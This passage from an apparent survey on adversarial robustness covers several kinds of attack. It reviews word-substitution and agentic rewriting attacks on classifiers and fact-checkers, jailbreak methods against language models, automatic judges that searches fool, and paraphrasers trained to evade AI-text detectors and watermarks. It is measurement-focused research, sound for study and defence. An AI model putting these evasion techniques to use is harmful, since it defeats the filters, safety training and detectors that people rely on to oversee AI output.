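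Several assumptions behind these proofs fail for neural text classifiers. Nelson and colleagues assume a fixed, deterministic classifier and an attacker who knows its features and can submit any combination of feature values. They acknowledge that a real attacker has to submit an actual email, and that it is generally difficult to construct one with the desired features. The same problem arises with embeddings, since most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any word. Adding up changes to separate features also can't capture how an edit affects the meaning of the whole text.

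Convexity is the most doubtful assumption. In the earlier example of words A and B, replacing either word alone left the text flagged, but replacing both let it pass. An attacker who tested one feature at a time, as the diamond method does, would wrongly conclude that evasion was impossible within that distance of the original text. Without convexity or a similar assumption, the attacker has no guarantee of success within a reasonable number of queries. Lowd and Meek describe an extreme case, a classifier that passes only two inputs. An attacker who knows the one further from the original can find the other only by luck or by trying exponentially many inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how many queries a neural text classifier can withstand.

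### Success within a fixed number of queries

Early word-substitution attacks relied on score feedback and used many queries. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* reports that a greedy attack on BERT classifiers needed an average of 1,134 queries on IMDB film reviews, 827 on Yelp reviews and 357 on news items. The film reviews averaged 215 words, so ranking the words by deleting each in turn took about 215 queries before the first substitution. The paper's method used earlier queries, including failed ones, to learn which words were worth changing. This cut the averages to 404, 471 and 188 without raising the classifiers' accuracy under attack. At one commercial service's prices, 1,000 queries cost between 50 cents and a dollar.

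In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) recorded how much each substitution had lowered the score on earlier texts and skipped those that had lowered it little. This reduced the number of queries by 32.6% on average, and under a tight query limit their attack was several times as successful as the attacks they compared it with. The method relies on records from earlier attacks on the same classifier, so someone with a single text to disguise would gain much less.

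Language models have since made attacks practical with far fewer queries, even when the target returns no scores. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on four systems that look up evidence for a political claim and label it true or false. The attack could make up to ten queries per claim and received only the label. One language model rewrote the claim, and a second revised the first one's instructions after each failure. A rewrite counted as a success only if it changed a correct verdict to a wrong one and passed automatic checks of meaning and fluency.

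Two of the targets, Verifact and ICL, were research systems that combine Google search with a language model. The third was Perplexity's commercial model with live web search, and the fourth was ClaimBuster, an older system that matches words. The table shows the success rates on a sample of 500 claims.

| Target | Accuracy on unaltered claims | Ten rewrites, instructions fixed | Ten rewrites, instructions revised |
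|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Most of the success came from having ten tries with a capable rewriter. With fixed instructions, the attacker used the label only to know when to stop. Revising the instructions after each failure added 4 to 10 percentage points on the three modern systems, with the largest gain on ICL.

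ClaimBuster's figure overstates its weakness because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer. The rates also appear to be shares of the claims that each system first judged correctly (412 for Verifact), although the paper's margins of error are based on all 500. If so, the true margins are slightly wider than the stated ones, which are at most ±4.3 points. Bethany and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so the stated margins also leave out variation between runs. No person checked the successful rewrites, so some may have changed the claim's meaning.

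### Success for a given amount of computing

Counting queries ignores differences in computing between attempts, though one may take thousands of times as much as another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plotted an attack's success rate against the number of arithmetic operations it had used, including those for running the target. They attacked ten language models, not filters, and counted an attack as successful if another language model judged that the target had complied with a harmful request. They used 200 requests from a public test set, allowed ten steps per request, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

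The comparison covers three types of attack. One follows the model's gradient, another has a second language model refine the request after each refusal, and the last applies ready-made templates at random. The table gives results for the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It reports computation as the average number of operations per request, in trillions, by the time the attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

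| Attack | Cost, small model | Cost, large model | Success in ten steps, small model | Success in ten steps, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Refinement | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

On the large model, refinement and templates had nearly the same success rate, but templates needed about 40% less computing to succeed on half of the requests. On one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, refinement succeeded more often in ten steps (75% versus 67%), but templates needed half as much computing to reach 50% success.

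Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against the gradient attack but poorly against templates. However, the twentyfold rise in the compute needed for the gradient attack overstates that protection. Each step takes the equivalent of about 130 runs of the target, and the larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters, so most of the rise comes from running a larger model. An attacker who uses a hosted model pays for queries rather than compute, so the extra operations may matter little to them.

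### What transfers from a substitute model

Ehghaghi and colleagues also used the gradient attack on a small substitute model and sent the results to Qwen3-8B, a larger model that stood in for a closed system. (The substitute is listed as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results but as a version of Tulu 3 in the description of the method.) The attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the substitute but on only 15% against the target. Success on the target rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further steps on the substitute helped little. The lower success rate on the target may be partly because Qwen3-8B is more resistant. They report no direct gradient attack on that model, but a direct attack on the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family succeeded on 36% of requests.

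Bethany and colleagues found even less transfer. They ran four word- and character-level attacks on a substitute classifier trained on political claims, and the best of them fooled the three modern systems on at most 3.9% of claims. This is weak evidence that transfer fails in general, because they limited the attacks to ten queries per claim even on the substitute, which a real attacker could query without limit. The substitute also had no access to the evidence that the targets looked up.

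Bethany and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their rewriter and the word-level attacks to rewriting, because the rewriter did far better even with fixed instructions. But only the rewriter could test its attempts on the real target, so the low figure does not show that rewriting is better than word substitution. Separating the two effects would require sending the targets rewrites selected using only the substitute model.

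### Why a success rate needs its budget and access

The success rate that Bethany and colleagues measured against Verifact depended heavily on the attacker's feedback and query limit. Within ten queries, Verifact misjudged 40% of claims when the attacker could test rewrites on it directly, and about 2% when the attacker had to work through the substitute. The attack also achieved between 60% and 75% of its final success within the first four attempts, so a limit of four would have reduced the 40% rate to roughly 24% to 30%. Verifact was clearly less robust than ICL when each faced ten attempts, since ICL's rate was 30%, but comparing Verifact's rate after four attempts with ICL's after ten could make Verifact look at least as robust.

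No standard correction can convert an attack's success rate at one budget into its rate at another, because the curves of success rate against budget for two systems can cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Under the refinement attack, the original model resisted better at low computing budgets and the safety-trained version resisted better at higher ones. Under the gradient attack, the safety-trained version did worse at every budget, and the attack succeeded on 67% of requests within ten steps, compared with 36% for the original. Whether the extra training made the model safer therefore depends on how much computing an attacker can use and whether they have the model's parameters.

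## Deciding whether a found input is a real failure

Most of the success rates reported so far count texts that changed a classifier's decision and passed some automatic checks. A changed decision is evasion only if the correct label has stayed the same. The question classifier that Roth and colleagues attacked sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. One word-replacement attack changed "How" to "When" in a question beginning "How can I get some free technical information". The classifier then moved the question from the description category to the number category, which includes dates. This counted as a success, even though the classifier had sorted the new question correctly.

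### Meaning, usefulness and the correct label

Three things can go wrong with a found input. It may no longer mean what the original meant, it may no longer serve the attacker's purpose, or the classifier's decision on it may be right. Suppose a toy spam filter blocks a message that offers a free prize and gives a link, and then lets each of these altered versions through:

| Alteration | Same meaning? | Still useful to the spammer? | Decision wrong? |
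|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "meeting" and "minutes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misspells the link | Nearly | No | Yes |
| Offers a free holiday instead | No | Yes | Yes |
| Becomes a warning about prize scams | No | No | No |

The filter fails on every version except the last. Its error on the misspelled link is real, though of no use to the spammer, and the holiday offer is still spam even though its meaning has changed.

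An edit can also preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct answer. For most tasks, though, an edit that preserves the meaning also preserves the label, which is why so many attacks check for meaning.

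Whether an altered text is useful depends on the attacker. A plagiarist needs a paper that still reads as grammatical, while people who download a pirated document may know it has been altered and not care.

### Human ratings of word substitutions

Morris and colleagues tested whether two published attacks, the greedy attack TextFooler and a genetic attack from 2018, kept the meaning of the texts they altered. Earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" two texts were, but readers may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words. Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average rating of 4.

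TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals.

They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints. Based on human ratings, they raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole texts. They also rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The table shows the results against BERT classifiers.

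| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | ASR, before | ASR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Some of the missing successes may have been valid, since a similarity threshold also rejects good substitutions and an average rating is weak evidence about any single text. But the original success rates clearly depended on loose matching of words. When Morris and colleagues removed only the threshold for swapped words, success on IMDB rose from 13.9% back to 87.1%. Removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. They concluded that the classifiers were relatively robust to synonym substitutions that preserve meaning and grammar, but left open how well the classifiers would handle careful paraphrases.

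Other studies agree that many of these attacks alter too much. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters tended to disagree that the substituted words preserved the meaning, although the papers proposing the attacks had suggested they did. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on abuse and sentiment classifiers, uses a more lenient test that checks only whether the original label still fits. Five people rated each of 5,581 altered texts, and the label still fit 67.6% of them. One attack had replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

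People also mislabel unaltered texts, so a study needs their error rate on the originals for comparison. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the texts altered by nine word-based attacks and to 88.78% of the originals. The alterations therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the 28% error rate on altered texts. The effect varied widely by attack. For four of the attacks, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on the originals, while for two others people did little better than guessing.

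*TF-Attack* (2024) reports a much smaller gap on film reviews, 93% for originals and 87% for altered texts. However, it excluded texts with widely differing ratings before averaging, which probably removed many of the doubtful ones.

### Checking rewrites by language models

A 2024 contest for attacks on misinformation classifiers scored each altered text by multiplying three numbers: 1 if the classifier's decision changed or 0 if it didn't, an automatic rating of similarity in meaning, and a measure of similarity in spelling. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes loosening an existing attack's threshold for substitute words and doubling the number of substitutes it could try. Against a BERT propaganda classifier, the attack's success rate rose from 69% to 80%, while the rating for meaning fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. The overall score rose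 from 0.43 to 0.49.

That trade is sound only if the similarity rating is reliable. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) notes that automatic measures in this contest agreed poorly with human judgement. Two linguists therefore compared its language-model rewrites with the output of an older attack and chose the version that better preserved the meaning. The comparison shows which attack changes the meaning less, but even the preferred version may have changed it.

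*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes a more direct check. It studied ordinary editing of scientific claims by a language model instructed to preserve their meaning. Four researchers judged 282 of the edited claims and found 81.8% consistent with the original. The share was 90.0% when the model had inserted a single decorative word, and 74.5% when it had polished the claim to impress reviewers.

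Those edits were made without a target classifier. An attack keeps only the rewrites that change the classifier's decision, and rewrites that change the meaning are more likely to do so, often because the new decision is correct. Suppose 18 of 100 rewrites change the meaning, and half of those change the decision, while only a tenth of the other 82 do. The attack then has about 17 successes, of which 9 are invalid. Reviewers who checked a random sample of all the rewrites would find about 82% acceptable and miss that more than half of the successes were invalid, so they need to check the successes themselves.

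They also have to agree with one another. Raw agreement is misleading when nearly every item gets the same answer, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two raters who each accept 90% of rewrites would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 86%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.22. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.83 for the same ratings. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap, with a kappa of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.71. They conclude that the raters agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. The overall share of valid rewrites may then be roughly right even though the verdict on any one rewrite is unreliable.

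### How a judge's errors add up

Human review is slow, so many studies leave the decision to an automatic judge, often a language model. Studies of attacks on language models depend on judges most, because someone has to decide whether the model's answer really supplies the harmful help. The judge is itself a text classifier, with its own detection rate and false-alarm rate.

Suppose 2% of attempts truly succeed, and a judge recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly passes 5% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts:

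| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes (20) | 18 | 2 |
| Real failures (980) | 49 | 931 |

The judge labels 67 of the 1,000 attempts as successes, a rate of 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. Of those 67, 49 (73%) are false, even though the judge is right on 94.9% of all attempts. If half of the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have reported a success rate of 47.5%, and only about 5% of its reported successes would have been false. A judge that performs well on a balanced set of examples can therefore perform badly on a target that rarely fails.

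Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If a is the true success rate, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, then on average

reported rate = d × a + f × (1 − a)

If d and f are known, solving this for a gives (reported rate − f) / (d − f), or 2% in the example. But when successes are rare, a small error in f can change the result a lot. A reported 6.7% would imply a true rate of 3.1% if the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, and 0.8% if it were 6%.

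Repeated attempts make false successes almost certain. Many studies count an item as a success if any of its N attempts succeeds, which is ASR@N. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false success against a target that never fails is

1 − 0.95^N

If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly passes at least one is 40% over 10 failed attempts and 99.4% over 100. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 failed attempts, the judge could wrongly pass only about one in 2,000. In practice, errors on similar outputs tend to occur together, which lowers the 99.4%, though never below the 5% for a single attempt.

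### How reliable automatic judges are

How reliable real judges appear depends heavily on what they have to decide. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on planting false documents in the sources that a language model consults, reports 96.43% agreement between an automatic judge and human annotators. They were deciding whether a response conveyed a known correct answer, which leaves little room for interpretation.

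Judging harmful compliance under attack is much harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five types of attack on four open language models, using 100 harmful requests. One automatic judge flagged outputs as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 harmful (22%), although the paper appears to attach the percentages to the wrong groups. On a balanced subset, where guessing would achieve 50% accuracy, four other judges averaged 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

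These figures cover only outputs that the first judge flagged as successes, so they don't measure the judges' accuracy on all outputs and can't be used to estimate how many successes the first judge missed. The selection removed plain refusals, which any judge would recognise, and left cases that had misled one judge or might well mislead another. But reported success rates count these same flagged outputs, so the low share of harmful ones still matters.

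Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on several kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Changing the threshold also helped little. For one judge and one target model, the chance that a harmful output scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

### When the search fools the judge

Roth and colleagues' rewriter learned to exploit gaps in its constraints, and a search can exploit a judge in the same way. Exploiting a judge doesn't even require a search. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites an experiment in which programs that gave the same answer to every question won surprisingly often on some tests scored by automatic judges.

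A search can exploit a judge's errors even if nobody intends it to. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes random changes to a request up to 10,000 times and counts a success if the judge flags any of the answers as harmful. Another uses the judge's verdicts as feedback, so it can improve its score by finding answers that the judge misclassifies. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the attacks proceeded.

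Correcting for these errors can reverse a ranking. The paper multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the random-change attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This correction is approximate because it ignores missed successes and treats an item with one flagged output like an item with twenty. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

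Using one judge to guide the search and another to score the result is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the two make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an attack that used two models for these jobs, both trained in the same way but on different data. Using the final judge for both jobs raised the success rate only modestly, which may mean that the search had exploited few errors or that the two models shared most of their errors.

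### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on a language model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack sampled 392 answers per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second produced a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

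They also tested how much repetition achieves on its own. They sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request, at a setting that makes answers more random, and a model that an earlier study had ranked among the safest complied with 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported success rates on this model of 88% for its best attack and less than 60% for most of the others, also with about 50 attempts. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an elaborate attack needs to beat plain repetition before its success can be attributed to its design.

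Some of the requests in that study were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of the provider's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The same problem arises with classifiers, because a spam filter makes no error when it lets through a message that was wrongly labeled as spam.

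A judge can make equally safe systems look different, even when both are tested with the same requests and the same number of attempts. Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On system A, it recognises 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge then reports a success rate of 46% for A and 60% for B. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a real case in which one model had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance.

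TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than the 2018 genetic attack because their constraints on word substitution were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent such confusion in their 2021 benchmark for defences. They limited every attack to 50 substitutes per word and a query budget of 50 times the length of the text. Attacks could change at most 30% of the words in news items and 10% in film reviews, and the altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. These shared limits make success rates comparable but don't ensure that the successes are valid. Morris and colleagues derived a threshold of 0.98 from human ratings, although the two numbers may come from different measures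 of similarity.

### What a study should report

Researchers should define what counts as a success before the search starts. The definition should state what the correct label depends on, how many attempts each item gets, which outputs go to the judge and how many raters must agree. Otherwise, researchers can raise the success rate afterwards by choosing a more lenient definition.

Human reviewers should judge a random sample of the reported successes, mixed with unaltered originals, without knowing which method produced each text. In Roth and colleagues' study, three co-authors rated the texts blind, and a majority vote decided each label. The untrained paraphraser kept the original label every time, while the trained one kept it 59% of the time, which shows that training against the classifier had made the rewrites less faithful. But the sample covered only 41 original texts, and Roth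 and colleagues warn that such percentages vary with the instructions and the strictness of the raters. The percentages are therefore safer for comparing methods within a study than across studies.

The report should give both the raters' raw agreement and a measure corrected for chance, and it should keep the disputed texts. Researchers can calculate the success rate twice, counting the disputed texts first as successful attacks and then as unsuccessful ones, to show how much the rate depends on them.

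Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting an automatic judge's performance separately for each target and each attack. Measuring both kinds of error means checking outputs that the judge rejected as well as those it passed, which requires many checks when successes are rare. In the example of 1,000 attempts, the 933 rejected outputs contain two missed successes, and a random sample of 200 would probably contain neither. The estimated error rates therefore need confidence intervals of their own. Researchers should also save every output and verdict, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that correcting a published success rate later is often infeasible without detailed records.

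## Tests of detectors of machine-written text

The correct label depends on how a text was produced, so an essay that one program writes and another rewrites is still machine-written, no matter how much its meaning changes. An attacker can therefore alter the text far more freely than when attacking a spam or abuse filter, as long as it still serves its purpose, which is the main limit.

### What the detectors measure

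Trained classifiers learn from examples of human and machine writing. OpenAI built two from RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, using the output of its 2019 model GPT-2. The MAGE detector learned from the more varied MAGE dataset. RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing program so that it would recognise rewritten text. A trained classifier relies on whatever pattern separates the two sets of examples, and a rewrite can remove that pattern or produce text unlike any of the examples.

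Statistical detectors use a language model to calculate how probable each word is, given the words before it. Machine-written text tends to consist of more probable words than human text. Suppose a simple detector averages the base-2 logarithms of these probabilities and flags a text if the average is above −3. A machine-written text whose words all have a probability of 1/4 averages −2, so the detector flags it. If a rewriter replaces half the words with words of probability 1/32, the average falls to −3.5 and the text passes. DetectGPT and its successor Fast-DetectGPT check whether a text is more probable than close variants of itself, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models.

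A watermark is a pattern that a developer adds to a language model's output. In KGW, a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding token (a word or part of a word) determine which tokens are on a "green list" at each step, and the model favours those tokens. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a human text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones by chance, and only about 1% of such texts will contain 117 or more. A watermarked text of the same length might contain 140.

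A rewriter without the key picks green tokens only about half the time. Replacing one token also changes the green list for the next, so a single edit can change whether two tokens count as green. If rewriting removes three-quarters of the surplus of green tokens, about 110 green tokens remain, which is too few to flag the text. In a text four times as long, the same rewriting would leave about 440, which is more than the 433 that would be enough to flag it.

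In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested the KGW watermark detector on watermarked passages of about 300 tokens. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one round of paraphrasing lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7% with one model and to 54.6% with another. Five rounds lowered it to below 20%. On passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did about as well as guessing after repeated paraphrasing. Human raters judged that 70% of the first model's paraphrases and 83% of the second's preserved the content well.

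### Steering a paraphrase with a detector

In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) used a detector to steer the paraphraser. As a language model writes the paraphrase, a guidance detector scores the possible next tokens, and the program keeps the one that makes the text look most human. This is a greedy search with score feedback. It can require thousands of scores per text, so a real attacker would probably use a downloaded detector as the guide. The program queries the detector under test only if that detector is also the guide.

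The tests used 2,000 human-written and 2,000 machine-written texts from the MAGE collection, and new texts from a watermarked Llama model to test the watermarks. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, with the larger of OpenAI's two detectors as the guide.

| Detector | Type | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, large | Trained | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
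| OpenAI, base | Trained | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | Trained | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | Trained | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | Statistical | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| KGW | Watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram | Watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

Guided paraphrasing cut the detection rate by an average of 88% of its starting value. That average gives equal weight to detectors that hardly worked before paraphrasing. RADAR's rate fell by 65%, but this was only 8 percentage points. The results for MAGE and the two watermarks are more informative, because those detectors caught at least three-quarters of the unaltered texts.

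Ordinary paraphrasing caused most of the weakening of the watermarks. It weakened KGW more than Unigram, which fits the difference in their designs. Unigram uses one fixed green list, so replacing a token does not change whether the next one counts as green.

Ordinary paraphrasing did not weaken Fast-DetectGPT, probably because the paraphraser was a language model with very predictable wording. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, averaged 14.9 for the machine texts and fell to 9.3 after ordinary paraphrasing. The guided paraphrases averaged 14.3, close to the human texts' average of 15.0.

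The attack also worked with three other guidance detectors, with average relative reductions of 81% to 87%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors come to characterize human writing in similar ways, so text that passes one tends to pass the rest. The attack was still more effective when the guide and the target were the same detector. The MAGE detector caught 14.2% of the texts when OpenAI's detector was the guide, but only 4.5% when MAGE was the guide.

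The language model GPT-4o rated 87% of the guided paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality. Guided paraphrases averaged 4.48, compared with 4.75 for ordinary ones. No human raters checked these scores.

### Training a rewriter against detectors

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a rewriter by reinforcement learning, as Roth and colleagues had done for film reviews. The reward depended mainly on the scores of two detectors and only slightly on similarity to the original. After training, the rewriter produced one version of each text without consulting any detector. The test used 14,656 machine texts from MAGE, and 15,310 human texts to set the thresholds. These are the detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate:

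| Detector | Used in training? | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, large | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Mean | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

The mean detection rate of 2.4% is close to chance. The detectors also flag 1% of human texts, and a detector that flagged 1% of all texts at random would catch 1% of the machine ones. The MAGE detector accounts for nearly all of the mean. The other three did worse than chance, flagging 0.2% of machine texts and 1% of human ones.

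Ranganath and Ramesh also report an attack success rate of 97.6%, but they count every text that a detector misses as a success. By that measure, the success rate is 55.0% for unaltered texts.

A detector can fail at one threshold and still separate machine-written text from human text. Researchers measure separation across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

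After the StealthRL attack, the AUROC was 0.89 for the MAGE detector but only 0.06 for Binoculars, which is far worse than guessing. Binoculars nearly always scored the rewritten texts as more human than the real human texts. A defender who noticed this could instead flag the texts with the most human-looking scores and reach an AUROC of about 0.94.

The rewriting also damaged the texts. A language-model judge gave them an average of 2.5 out of 5 for quality and 2.6 for similarity in meaning, compared with 3.8 and 4.1 for ordinary paraphrases. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) retested StealthRL in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* and included an example in which it reduced a news story to its first sentence.

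In a later test, the MAGE detector caught 21.1% of StealthRL's rewrites at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 8.9% in the original study. At its default threshold, it caught 97.9%. RADAR, which the original study had not included, detected more of the texts after StealthRL rewrote them. On texts from RAID, another test collection, its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 36.9% to 66.3%. StealthRL's success against two unseen detectors therefore did not extend to every other detector.

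Wang and colleagues trained a rewriter, DEPO, to evade detection while keeping the average similarity to the original at or above 0.85 on BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings in context. They tested it on 1,600 machine texts from MAGE. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the MAGE detector, whose scores had guided the training, caught 92.2% of the originals, 72.4% of ordinary paraphrases and 4.3% of DEPO's versions. A language-model judge rated DEPO's texts 4.94 out of 5 for preserving meaning and ordinary paraphrases 4.96.

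This is stronger evidence of a weakness than StealthRL's result, because the rewrites appear to be usable. But the minimum applies to the average, so individual texts may fall well below it, and again no people checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

When Wang and colleagues raised the minimum BERTScore to 0.90, evasion almost disappeared, and the detector gave the rewritten texts an average probability of 98% of being machine-written. Faithful rewrites may still be able to evade detection, because this minimum rules out even ordinary paraphrases. They score only about 0.85, since BERTScore penalises changes of wording as well as changes of meaning.

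DEPO's success transferred unevenly to other detectors. At thresholds that balanced false alarms and misses, Binoculars missed 47% of the originals and 92% of DEPO's versions, but it also missed 74% of ordinary paraphrases. RADAR, at its default threshold, missed 28% of the originals and 36% of DEPO's versions. A separate rewriter that Wang and colleagues trained against RADAR reduced RADAR's detection rate on RAID texts from 36.9% to 3.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate. That rewriter got 19% of its texts past the MAGE detector's default threshold, compared with 86% for the one trained against MAGE.

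A specialised detector performed better. Wang and colleagues trained one on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and tested it on reviews from later years. At its default threshold, it missed 41% of DEPO's rewritten reviews, but its AUROC was still about 0.99. With a lower threshold, it would therefore have caught most of the reviews it missed, with few false alarms.

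The three studies tested a narrow set of openly available detectors. Both 2026 studies used a lightweight version of Binoculars built on two GPT-2 models, and neither tested watermarks. The MAGE collection dates from 2023, so its machine texts come from much older models than those in use today.

### A limit on any detector

These experiments leave open whether a better detector could withstand rewriting. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every detector, whatever its design. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing, which the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines as

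TV = max over E of |P(human text is in E) − P(machine text is in E)|

where E can be any set of texts. If some set contains 60% of machine texts and 10% of human texts, and no other set shows a larger gap, TV is 0.5. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

If E is the set of texts that a detector flags at some threshold, the two probabilities are its false-alarm rate and its detection rate. Their difference can't exceed TV, so

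detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

and the detection rate can't exceed 1 either. The area under this limit, as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 1, gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, it is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector can catch at most 51% of machine texts in the first case and 11% in the second. It can catch 90% at that false-alarm rate only if TV is at least 0.89.

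The bound is simple mathematics and holds for any two sources of text. The claim that TV will shrink as language models improve is more contestable. Sadasivan and colleagues support it with small models trained on artificial text, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and with estimates for GPT-2 models of different sizes. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they imitated. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring TV for real human writing is extremely difficult, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a current limit.

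How well a detector can work also depends on which sources it has to separate. A model that imitates one student may be harder to tell from that student than from people in general. A watermark makes detection easier by moving the model's output away from human writing, which raises the total variation distance (TV) between the two, though paraphrasing can lower it again.

### More text from the same source

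In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine many texts from one source, such as a social media account's posts. Even if the total variation distance between human and machine writing is small for one text, it approaches 1 for collections of n texts as n grows.

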